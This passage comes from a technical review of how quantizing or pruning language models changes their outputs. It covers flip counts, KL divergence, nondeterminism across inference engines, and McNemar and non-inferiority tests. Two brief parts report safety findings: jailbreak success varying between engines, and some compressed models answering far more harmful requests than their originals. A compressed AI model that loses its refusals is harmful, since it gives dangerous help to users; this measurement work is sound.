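The formula is exact when each question is marked right or wrong and all questions have equal weight. The table shows its results for invented builds on a test of 1,000 questions.

| Flips | Share that are improvements | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | −0.8 points |
| 20 | 50% | 0 |
| 60 | 50% | 0 |
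| 60 | 55% | +0.6 points |
| 200 | 20% | −12 points |

A build with 60 flips can therefore outscore one with 20. Among the close builds, KL divergence tracked the number of flips better than their direction. Its correlation with the number of flips was +0.94 for Qwen and +0.55 for Devstral, while its correlation with the share of flips that were improvements was −0.14 and −0.41, neither statistically significant. Across all the builds, including the damaged ones, the correlation with that share was much stronger, at −0.70 and −0.86.

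This fits the earlier account of near-ties, in which gains and losses nearly balance under mild compression but not under severe compression.

The formula also helps explain why a real but small advantage would be hard to detect. Suppose 45% of flips are improvements in every close build. On 1,000 questions, a build with 20 flips then loses 0.2 points on average, and one with 60 flips loses 0.6. But if the direction of each flip is largely a matter of chance, the second build's score will typically vary around that average by about 8 questions (the square root of 60), or 0.8 points. The build with lower KL divergence would score slightly better on average, but the other would often win a particular comparison.

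Nikolić and colleagues also measured KL divergence on individual coding problems. For five Qwen builds, the divergence was only 8–22% higher on problems the build failed than on problems it solved. They then compared one ByteShape build with each of the five on the problems that only one of the two solved. The build with the lower KL divergence on a problem was the one that solved it 42–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

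The second test is less informative than it seems. The ByteShape build had at least twice the average KL divergence of any rival, so the rule probably selected the rival on most problems. The result may mainly reflect that the ByteShape build did well on these problems.

Nikolić and colleagues suggest that the task matters because many different programs can solve the same coding problem, while a small deviation in a calculation can spoil every later step. KL divergence did predict scores among the close Qwen builds on one test, which presented mathematics problems as images, when the model reasoned before answering (a correlation of −0.51). This supports their suggestion, but with so many tests, one such result could be chance.

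### Equal KL, very different scores

Felicio found a more extreme case with pruning. Two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL divergence from the original model on GSM8K, 0.10 nats, and changed its top token almost equally often. Magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points. Wanda, which also accounts for the inputs each weight multiplies, raised it by 4.8 points.

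This is a single comparison, and the small gain may be noise, but the 38-point gap is too large to dismiss. It could depend on which tokens changed, since changing a digit does harm while changing a linking word usually doesn't. The KL divergence here was also above Nikolić and colleagues' cut-offs for close builds. So even where KL divergence generally predicts damage, it can fail badly when the versions come from different compression methods.

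Unsloth cites a similar case involving GGUF builds of MiniMax M2.5. In tests by Benjamin Marie, an independent tester who writes The Kaitchup, Unsloth's own IQ2_XXS build did better on coding and knowledge than AesSedai's IQ3_S build, although it was 11 GB smaller and had a higher KL divergence (0.355 compared with 0.244). (Unsloth's page swaps the labels for perplexity and KL divergence, as the model card *MiniMax M2.5 GGUF* confirms.)

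Marie's tests used only a few hundred questions, and Marie (2026), in *Summary of Qwen3.5 GGUF Evaluations + My Evaluation Method*, advises against reading much into changes of up to about 10% in the number of errors. The Kaitchup also found that even 4-bit builds of MiniMax M2.5 could perform far below the original, whereas Qwen3.5-397B lost almost nothing at 2 bits. A format that is safe for one model can therefore badly damage another, and a user would miss the damage without also testing the original.

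### When the closest build is the best one

Users who rely on earlier tests of the original model may want the build that behaves most like it. They may prefer a build with 20 flips to one with 60, even if the second scores half a point higher. KL divergence suits this purpose well if all the figures come from the same text and set-up. Encouragingly, KL divergence on Wikipedia text ranked the close Qwen builds well by how many results changed on coding, mathematics and tool calling, although the relation was weaker for Devstral.

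Having few flips also limits how far the score can fall. If only 20 answers out of 1,000 change between right and wrong, the score can drop by at most 2 points. KL divergence doesn't guarantee a particular number of flips, but a build with a much lower KL divergence will usually have fewer, which limits the possible drop on similar questions. This reasoning doesn't extend to refusals of harmful requests, because Wikipedia text doesn't test them.

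Nikolić and colleagues recommend using KL divergence to filter out damaged builds, which it does well. Among the Devstral builds above their cut-off, the correlation between KL divergence and score was −0.94. A user who wants the highest score can discard the damaged builds first, then test the remaining few on the intended task.

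## How many outputs change with no compression at all?

Even an uncompressed model that always picks the most probable token can answer the same question differently on two runs. Some of the changes that evaluators attribute to compression would therefore have happened anyway. The noise floor is the share of outputs that change when someone reruns the same model, or runs it with different software or hardware. It was below 1% in the most careful test on multiple-choice decisions, well under the effect of 4-bit quantization, but it can exceed 90% for long written replies.

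### Why the order of addition matters

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In the BF16 format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, and any result between the two has to round to one of them. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with a = 0.0016, b = 0.0027 and c = 1:

$$(a+b)+c = 0.0043 + 1 = 1.0043 \;\to\; 1.0078$$

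$$b+c = 1.0027 \to 1, \qquad a+(b+c) = 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016 \;\to\; 1$$

The sum of the two small numbers is large enough to affect the result, but each number is rounded away when added to 1 on its own. In FP32, which uses 32 bits, both orders give 1.0043.

To save time, a GPU splits the long sums in each layer into parts and then combines their totals. A different split changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the logits. The difference rarely matters unless the top two tokens are nearly tied. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. With a different set-up, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it continued with "have" instead.

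### Why the order changes

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to how the GPU schedules its parallel threads. Horace He's article for Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), disputes this common explanation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result every time, and the calculations that produce text don't normally depend on which thread finishes first.

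He argues that the main cause is batch size. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation on the GPU, split their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The result for one request therefore depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see.

To measure the effect, He gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model wrote 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that always add in the same order, all 1,000 replies were the same. These kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

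Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Their often-cited figure for accuracy swings, up to 9%, is the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the AIME'24 mathematics test. The test has only 30 problems, so 9% is about three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was only 1%, although more than 90% of its replies differed between set-ups.

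When the models calculated in FP32, only 2.2% of the MATH500 replies differed. Full FP32 takes twice as much memory and running time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues also stored the weights in BF16 and converted them to FP32 for each calculation. This used 34% less memory than full FP32, and less than 3.4% of the replies differed.

### When the software changes more than the arithmetic

An inference engine, such as llama.cpp, vLLM or Hugging Face's transformers library, is a program that loads a model and generates text with it. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five uncompressed models in six engines on the same GPU, with the same prompts and greedy decoding. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K in transformers but 61.9% in Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp. The final answers differed on 27% of the questions.

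Rounding explains little of that gap. Ollama penalizes repeated tokens by default, and turning the penalty off raised the model's accuracy by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, and removing it raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Neither setting affected Qwen3-4B much, and its GSM8K scores in the six engines were within 0.4 points of each other.

Purely numerical differences had smaller effects and didn't consistently raise or lower scores. Engines often save the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them, which changes how later sums are split. Turning this reuse off raised DeepSeek's score on GPQA, a science test with 198 questions, by seven questions in Ollama and lowered it by one question in llama.cpp.

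*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) found that prompt handling alone can change scores. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications, and the transformers library used the same copy of Llama-3.2-1B but formatted the prompts differently, and their scores differed by an average of 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three models of about a billion parameters, the choice of software accounted for roughly 39% of the variation in scores under default settings.

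Someone who tests the original model in transformers and a GGUF file in Ollama could easily mistake the effect of a repetition penalty for damage from compression. Differences between engines can mislead safety tests in the same way. Pape and colleagues found that, for the uncompressed DeepSeek model, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) varied by 8.9 points between engines.

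### The noise floor next to quantization

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measures both kinds of change on the same questions. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested two of Cloudflare's decision models, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion), which choose from listed options without writing a reply. They took 200 questions from each of 12 public tasks, such as working out what a bank customer wants, and ran all 2,400 on one NVIDIA GB10 computer.

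The table shows how many decisions changed. It counts every change in the chosen option, including from one wrong option to another.

| What changed | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Engine, transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
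| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| **Quantization to Q8_0** | 21 (0.88%) | 25 (1.04%) |
| **Quantization to FP8** | 51 (2.12%) | 39 (1.62%) |
| **Quantization to Q4_K_M** | 139 (5.79%) | 84 (3.50%) |
| **Quantization to NVFP4** | 139 (5.79%) | 136 (5.67%) |

The sources other than quantization changed between 0 and 0.92% of decisions. The change in the kernel row can happen unnoticed, because transformers selects the kernel according to which other packages are installed, and the version in this test didn't output which one it selected. The vLLM restarts also include some variation in batches, since the server handled up to 16 requests at once.

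All the 4-bit versions caused clearly more changes than every other source. For the 8-bit versions, 29 of 32 comparisons with the other sources showed a clear difference, and the three exceptions all involved Q8_0. On Clef-flash, Q8_0 caused 21 changes, which was not clearly different from the 20 caused by restarting the NVFP4 version. On Clef, it caused 25, which was not clearly different from the 22 caused by the NVFP4 restart or the 16 caused by moving the original to llama.cpp.

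A restart is an unlikely cause of the Q8_0 changes, because Q8_0 ran in llama.cpp, where restarting the original model changed nothing. The comparison with NVFP4 shows only that 8-bit quantization in one engine changes about as many decisions as restarting a 4-bit model in another, not that the Q8_0 changes are noise.

Blagojevich and Sunderland wrote down five predictions before analysing the quantization results, and two failed. They expected FP8 to change no more decisions than restarting the BF16 model, but on Clef-flash FP8 changed 51 decisions and restarting changed none. They also expected changing the engine to matter at least as much as 8-bit quantization, but it mattered less. Both predictions failed again on Clef. The second result may not generalize, because changing the engine altered as many answers as Q8_0 did in the larger test of small decision models described earlier.

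The other three predictions held: 4-bit quantization changed more outputs than any other source, the kernel's effect was within the range seen across vLLM restarts, and llama.cpp gave identical results after a restart.

One restart isn't enough to measure how many decisions change between runs of the same model. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started Clef's NVFP4 version a third time, it differed from the second run on 4 decisions and from the first on 22. The first run had compiled its code from scratch and processed more questions, and they couldn't tell which of these mattered. The total effect of quantization varied much less. The three runs differed from the original model on 137, 139 and 137 decisions, although not always the same ones.

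Blagojevich and Sunderland also ran the quantized versions on the full set of 31,275 questions. Clef's Q4_K_M version got six fewer right than the original, a fall of 0.02 percentage points. But it gave a different answer on 1,000 questions, of which 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong option to another.

This comparison also includes a change of engine, because the original ran in transformers and the Q4_K_M version in llama.cpp. Moving the uncompressed model to llama.cpp changed 156 decisions. Even if all 156 were among the 436 that got worse, the uncompressed model still got the other 280 right in llama.cpp. Quantization therefore made at least 280 correct decisions wrong, although the net change across the whole comparison was six.

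These results come from two related models on one computer. The models also make each decision in a single step, so a small numerical difference cannot grow over a long reply.

### Long replies and agent tasks

*Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) measures what happens when the order of a model's sums can change. An agent sends its whole history back to the server at every step, so most servers reuse the saved results for the part they have already processed. The server computed many of those results one token at a time. If it started afresh, it would process the tokens in large groups, which can change the order of the sums.

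Patodiya gave models 80 tasks that required calling software tools, with about ten requests per task. The server handled one request at a time with greedy decoding. With reuse turned off, repeated runs produced identical tokens. The table shows how often turning reuse on changed what Qwen2.5-7B did in llama.cpp, averaged over ten different task orders.

| Weights | Tasks with a change |
|---|---|
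| F16 | 37.4% |
| Q8_0 | 59.5% |
| Q4_K_M | 82.5% |
| Q3_K_M | 77.1% |

The quantized versions were much more sensitive to the same change in serving, so a compressed version's noise floor can be much higher than the original's. More frequent near-ties explain little of this, because they were at most about 1.2 times as common in the quantized versions. But reuse shifted the log-probability margin between the top two tokens by a median of 0.16 at Q4_K_M, compared with 0.028 at F16.

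The cause seems to be the arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for quantized weights, not the rounded weights themselves. When Patodiya converted the Q4_K_M weights back to a 16-bit file and ran them with the ordinary 16-bit kernels, only 33.4% of tasks changed. Other engines may behave differently. In vLLM, reuse changed 54–63% of tasks for two uncompressed models, but Patodiya didn't test quantized models in that engine.

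llama.cpp also has another cache, on by default, that stores whole conversations. Running the same tasks twice with this cache on changed 38.8% of them at Q4_K_M, compared with 1.2% with it off. The perfect reproducibility that Blagojevich and Sunderland found in llama.cpp therefore doesn't extend to every way of using it.

On GSM8K, reuse changed 3.5% of the original model's replies and 41.5% to 48% of the quantized versions' replies. But in only 20 of 1,300 pairs of replies was one right and the other wrong. The reply with reuse was right in 13 of those and wrong in 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent tasks don't show whether reuse makes results worse, because the models solved fewer than one in five of them.

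### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison runs the original and compressed models in the same engine, with the same prompts, batch size and cache settings, and with the same kernels where the formats allow. Quantized weights often need different kernels, and the measured effect of compression then includes the effect of changing kernels.

The comparison also needs a rerun of the original as a control, and preferably several reruns of both models after restarting the server. Suppose a compressed version changes 60 answers out of 1,000, and a rerun of the original changes 20. The compressed version must differ from the rerun on at least 40 answers, because the rerun changed only 20 and so can match it on at most 20 of the 60. Subtracting one count from the other doesn't give the exact effect of compression, because changes from different sources can cancel. On Clef-flash, for example,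 the FP8 version differed from the original on 51 decisions when both ran in the same engine, but on only 47 when the original ran in transformers.

Counting how many replies differ is almost useless when the replies are long. If 90% of an uncompressed model's replies change with the GPU and batch size, finding that 90% of a compressed model's replies differ from the original's is not evidence that compression changed them. Evaluators can instead compare whether the models' final answers are right, or use teacher forcing, which means giving both models the same text and comparing their predictions for each next token.

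## How can one test whether the compressed model is worse?

If a compressed model scores slightly lower than the original, it may really be worse, or it may have scored lower by chance and might do slightly better than the original on another set of similar questions. These cases are much easier to tell apart when both models answer the same questions. The standard method is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

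### Counting the questions that flip

Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 questions, with these invented results:

| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Compressed right** | 4,550 | c = 410 |
| **Compressed wrong** | b = 490 | 4,550 |

Here b counts the losses and c the gains. As shown earlier, the drop in accuracy is the difference between them divided by the number of questions, N:

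$$\text{accuracy drop} = \frac{b-c}{N} = \frac{80}{10{,}000} = 0.8 \text{ points}$$

To judge whether 80 is a large difference, let D be 1 for a question that only the original gets right, −1 for one that only the compressed version gets right, and 0 for the rest. The accuracy drop is the average of D. If neither model is better, D averages zero over all possible questions, so its variance is the average of D². Since D² is 1 for every flip and 0 otherwise, that average is the flip rate. Averaging over N independent questions divides the variance by N:

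$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy drop}) = \frac{\text{flip rate}}{N}$$

The difference b − c has a standard deviation of √(b + c) = √900 = 30 questions. The observed difference of 80 is therefore 80/30 = 2.67 standard deviations above zero, which is called the z-score. If the models were equally good, a drop at least this large would occur about 0.4% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

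A common mistake is to treat the two scores as independent. At 50% accuracy, each model's number of right answers has a variance of N/4 = 2,500, so the difference between two independent totals has a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71. The z-score is then 1.13, with a p-value of 13%, and the evaluator misses the drop. This calculation includes the variation from drawing easy or hard questions, but that variation affects both models alike when they answer the same questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends the paired comparison even for unrelated models, because many of the same questions are usually hard for both.

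McNemar's test also has an exact form. If neither model is better, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With n = b + c flips, the chance of at least b losses is

$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

This again gives about 0.4% for the example. The exact test is rather cautious when there are few flips. For 8 losses and 2 gains, it gives a p-value of 5.5%. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) favours the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. This lowers the p-value to 3.3%. With hundreds of flips, the two versions nearly agree.

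### Which compressed models got worse?

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied the exact test to compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1. They used 25,282 questions from six benchmarks covering reasoning, science, mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. For the 70B model, they left out the 5,000 mathematics questions because even the uncompressed model scored near zero due to a problem with reading its answers.

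They first retested the uncompressed 8B model in four ways: with the same command, in different software, on one GPU instead of eight, and on an older type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped, but accuracy didn't fall significantly in any run. The table shows two of these runs and several compressed versions.

| Model and version | Flips (%) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy drop (points) | p-value |
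|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same command again | 1.31 | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, older GPU | 2.73 | 327 | 363 | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8B, FP8 | 8.71 | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, FP8 cache | 9.03 | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.63 | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | below 0.00001 |
| 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 4.18 | 485 | 362 | 0.61 | 0.00001 |
| 70B, FP8 cache | 4.18 | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 0.025 |
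| Mistral, 4-bit weights | 10.64 | 1,454 | 1,235 | 0.87 | 0.00001 |

The two FP8 versions of the 8B model had nearly the same flip rate. In one, gains and losses were almost equal. The other, which kept the original weights but ran the key-value cache and attention in FP8, had 199 more losses than gains. Because of a software bug, this version answered the mathematics questions on one GPU instead of eight, but that explains little of the net loss. The uncompressed model lost a net 18 of those questions when moved to one GPU, while the version with the FP8 cache lost a net 101.

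The two 70B versions in the table had 847 and 848 flips, but one lost twice as much accuracy as the other. So the flip rate alone would not have shown which version was worse for either model.

A significant drop doesn't prove that compression caused it. The 4-bit version of the 70B model scored 17.7%, against the original's 57.2%. A spot check in other software found a much smaller loss, so Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in vLLM, the engine they used. Scoring rules can also have a large effect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026; not the Singh of the rare-word study) changed only the rule for extracting answers from a model's replies, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. McNemar's test can't distinguish such a difference from the effect of compression.

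### Combining several benchmarks

A compressed model may get slightly worse at everything or much worse at one thing. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine benchmarks, each suited to a different pattern of damage:

- **The pooled test** adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks and applies McNemar's test to the totals. It gave the p-values in the table above.
- **The largest-drop test** calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and takes the highest value. It then simulates fair coin tosses for every flip, many times over, and counts how often the highest value is at least as large.
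- **Fisher's method** calculates a p-value for each of the T benchmarks and adds up −2 ln p. If the models are equally good and the benchmarks independent, the sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom.

In their simulations, the pooled test was best at detecting a small loss spread across all the benchmarks, and the largest-drop test was best at detecting a loss confined to one benchmark. Fisher's method ranked between them in both cases.

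The choice of test changed the result for a version of the 8B model with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Over all the questions, it lost 577 correct answers and gained 549, which gave an unremarkable pooled p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, the science test, it lost 17 and gained only 4, and the largest-drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.013. The pooled test gives every question equal weight, so the 1,192 questions in GPQA count for far less than the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

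Kübler and colleagues classify a version as worse if any of the three p-values is below 5%. Using three tests increases the risk of a false alarm to as much as 15%, although it was usually lower in their simulations. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 1.7%.

The detection they highlight most, the 0.29-point drop for the 70B model with an FP8 cache, doesn't meet that stricter standard. Its three p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, so it is weaker evidence than they suggest when they say the tests can confidently detect drops of 0.3%. The 0.61-point drop for the 8-bit version easily meets the standard.

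### How many questions does a test need?

The number of questions needed depends on the flip rate as well as the size of the drop. Let δ be the true drop, written as a fraction. For a one-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of questions must be about

$$N = (1.645+0.842)^2\,\frac{\text{flip rate}}{\delta^2} \approx 6.18\,\frac{\text{flip rate}}{\delta^2}$$

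The cut-off for significance is 1.645 standard deviations. For the test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result, the expected result has to be another 0.842 standard deviations beyond the cut-off. The table gives the numbers this formula produces, alongside those obtained by treating the scores as independent.

| True drop | Flip rate of 3% | Flip rate of 9% | Scores treated as independent (50% accuracy) |
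|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 460 | 1,390 | 7,730 |
| 1 point | 1,860 | 5,560 | 30,910 |
| 0.5 points | 7,420 | 22,260 | 123,650 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many questions. For the same drop, more flips make the test less sensitive, because more chance variation can hide the difference. Calculating how many questions are needed to detect a given drop therefore requires an estimate of the flip rate.

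Questions that both models always get right or always get wrong take computing time but don't help tell the models apart. Kübler and colleagues looked for these questions by running the uncompressed 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some random sampling. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. Removing those questions cut the test to a little over half its length but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the FP8 cache.

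The saving is most useful when testing many versions of one model. However, the shortened test no longer measures ordinary accuracy. It also leaves out questions that the original model reliably gets right, so it will miss any damage that faulty compression does to those answers.

### Do flips matter if accuracy holds up?

Kübler and colleagues object to judging compressed models by their flips. Dutta and colleagues had described accuracy changes of up to 2% as negligible and flip rates of 5% or more as potentially significant. When Kübler and colleagues used these figures as cut-offs for comparison, neither detected the 0.61-point loss in the 8-bit version of the 70B model. The flip cut-off also flagged the FP8 version of the 8B model, whose accuracy didn't fall.

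They also object that theory doesn't predict how many flips there should be. It does predict that if two models are equally accurate, gains and losses should be equal on average, which McNemar's test can check. Expecting zero flips is too strict, because even the uncompressed model's scores flip when it runs on different hardware.

This last argument is too strong if the question is whether behaviour has changed. Reruns of the original provide a measured value for comparison, though not a theoretical one. The FP8 version of the 8B model flipped 8.7% of the scores, at least three times as many as any of the four uncompressed runs. It was about as accurate as the original, but its behaviour differed on many more questions than reruns or hardware changes would explain.

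Dutta and colleagues care about that difference because they want a replacement to mimic the original, and they treat flips as a warning, not as proof of harm. The two groups use the same table to answer different questions. The difference b − c shows whether the compressed model is less accurate, and the total b + c, compared with the total for a rerun, shows how much its behaviour has changed.

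Helcig and colleagues define two separate standards for a compressed model. A "task-lossless" model keeps its benchmark accuracy within the range that random sampling would produce in the original. A "distribution-lossless" model must also give nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original, with an expected acceptance rate of at least 0.99. With their method, some models met the first standard at 3.3 bits per weight, but the second took 5 to 6 bits. A user who needs the compressed model to behave like the original therefore needs a considerably larger file than one who needs only the same accuracy.

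### Why "no significant drop" doesn't mean "equally good"

A small test can miss a real loss. With 500 questions and a flip rate of 9%, a true drop of 2 points would be statistically significant only about 44% of the time. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, a non-significant result is not evidence that there is no difference. Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the claim relied on a test that had merely failed to find a difference.

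To show that a compressed model is good enough, an evaluator first has to set a margin, the largest drop that would be acceptable. A non-inferiority test then checks whether the data rule out a drop larger than the margin. An equivalence test also checks whether they rule out a gain larger than the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), and recommends setting the margin in advance, at the smallest difference that would matter.

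The evaluator can calculate a 90% confidence interval for the drop, which is the observed drop plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. The models are equivalent at the 5% level if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. For non-inferiority, only the upper end has to be below the margin. The table applies this to four invented results with a margin of 2 points and a flip rate of 9%.

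| Questions | Losses and gains | Drop (points) | 90% interval | Significant drop? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 490 and 410 | 0.8 | 0.3 to 1.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 450 and 450 | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 600 and 300 | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 | Yes | No |
| 500 | 24 and 21 | 0.6 | −1.6 to 2.8 | No | No |

In the first row, which is the example from the start of this section, the compressed model is almost certainly worse, but by less than 2 points. *NOLLI* (2026), which introduces a set of puzzles in English and Korean, reports a real case of this kind. Four models did detectably better in one language than in the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, well within the stated margin of 10. In the last row, the test is too small to settle either question.

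The FP8 version of Llama-3.1-8B passes a strict non-inferiority test. The counts that Kübler and colleagues published give a 90% interval for the change in score that runs from a gain of 0.35 points to a drop of 0.26. The data therefore rule out a drop larger than about 0.3 points on questions like these, which is a stronger result than not finding a drop.

If the two models are equally good, a non-inferiority test needs the number of questions given in the earlier table of sample sizes, with the margin in place of the true drop. If the compressed model is slightly worse, the test needs more. Singh calculated such numbers from 1,707 published comparisons between original and compressed models, each on one test or part of a test. For a margin of 2 points and a typical flip rate, MMLU needs 2,164 questions and GPQA needs 749. GPQA needs fewer, even though it is harder, because compression flipped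 4.8% of its scores, compared with 14% for MMLU.

Singh presents these as the numbers of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test, but they give that chance only for a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test has to rule out a meaningful difference in both directions, which lowers the chance to about 60%. Raising it to 80% would take nearly 40% more questions, or about 3,000 for MMLU.

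Most of the published comparisons were inconclusive. Singh examined 309 comparisons of fairly recent quantized models from the company Red Hat and found that 17% showed equivalence within 2 points, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% showed neither. A few showed both. The large share of inconclusive results partly reflects how developers divide up their benchmarks, since many of the comparisons covered only a small number of questions.

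Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as its original. None had a margin set in advance or came with the question-by-question results needed for a paired test. Of the 11 claims with enough detail to check the test size, 10 were based on enough questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula, although Singh had to estimate the flip rates.

The same approach works for scores that aren't simply right or wrong. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) had a judge rate replies and set the margin at 0.3 rating points, smaller than any difference the judge had called noticeable in pilot tests. Kaplan also included two versions known to be damaged, to check that the method could detect a real loss. It found both worse, in the right order, but the measured losses were about twice as large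 as predicted. Kaplan attributes this to the new test's random sampling and added multi-step problems.

### Repeated answers

When a model samples its answers at random, each score depends partly on luck. Asking every question several times reduces the effect of luck but doesn't increase the number of different questions. Treating ten answers to each of 500 questions as answers to 5,000 different questions would make the p-value far too small.

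Kübler and colleagues instead average each model's scores on each question and compare the two averages. They then randomly reverse the sign of each question's difference many times and count how often the overall drop is at least as large as the real one. This permutation test also works for graded scores. On TruthfulQA, they measured how closely the 8B model's answers matched the wording of correct ones. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.00001 for the 4-bit version. The p-value was 0.042 when they first reduced every score to pass or fail, because this discarded much of the information.

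Repetition helps most when the test is small. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points when each model answers every question ten times instead of once. Further repeats would help less and less, because they don't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of questions. For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, Miller suggests scoring the probability of the right answer directly, which removes the random variation from sampling answers. Scoring probabilities can also detect a decline that hasn't yet changed any answers.

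### Related questions

McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate the same question into several languages. Suppose a test has ten questions on each passage, and the compressed model loses 30 correct answers and gains 10. Treating these 40 changes as independent gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.001. But if the losses come from misreading three passages and the gains come from one other passage, there are only four independent changes, three of them losses. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least three of the four would be losses 31% of the time.

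Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between scores within a group. For models from Anthropic, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. These figures are for single models' scores, and the correction for a paired comparison may be larger or smaller. Another solution is to resample whole groups instead of single questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for questions asked in several paraphrased forms.

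### Many builds at once

If someone runs independent tests on 20 harmless builds at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly worse. Holm's method reduces this risk. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first that isn't small enough. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the builds it flags. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies these corrections to every comparison in the analysis, not just those the user chooses to report.

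The 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B that did badly on GPQA had a smallest p-value of 0.013, or 0.04 after correcting for the three ways of combining benchmarks. But Kübler and colleagues tested 13 compressed versions. If all 13 had been harmless, chance could have produced a result this strong in at least one of them up to about 40% of the time. Retesting the 8-bit version on new science questions would be a better guide than the original p-value.

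Such corrections also make real damage harder to detect, so a build that isn't flagged after correction still needs a non-inferiority test with a stated margin.

Even a convincing difference between two compressed models may not apply to the methods that produced them. Singh compressed four models to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, five times each, using a different random sample of text to fit the quantizer each time. Which method scored higher depended on the sample in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. McNemar's test can show that one compressed model is better than another, but comparing the methods requires several compressed models from each.

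## Do compressed models that pass quality checks still refuse harmful requests?

Many compressed chat models still refuse harmful requests, as they were trained to, but perplexity and ordinary benchmark questions don't test this. In several audits, some compressed models answered far more harmful requests than the originals did, even though their quality scores barely changed. Other versions with the same number of bits refused about as often as before, and some refused more.

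### Counting refusals

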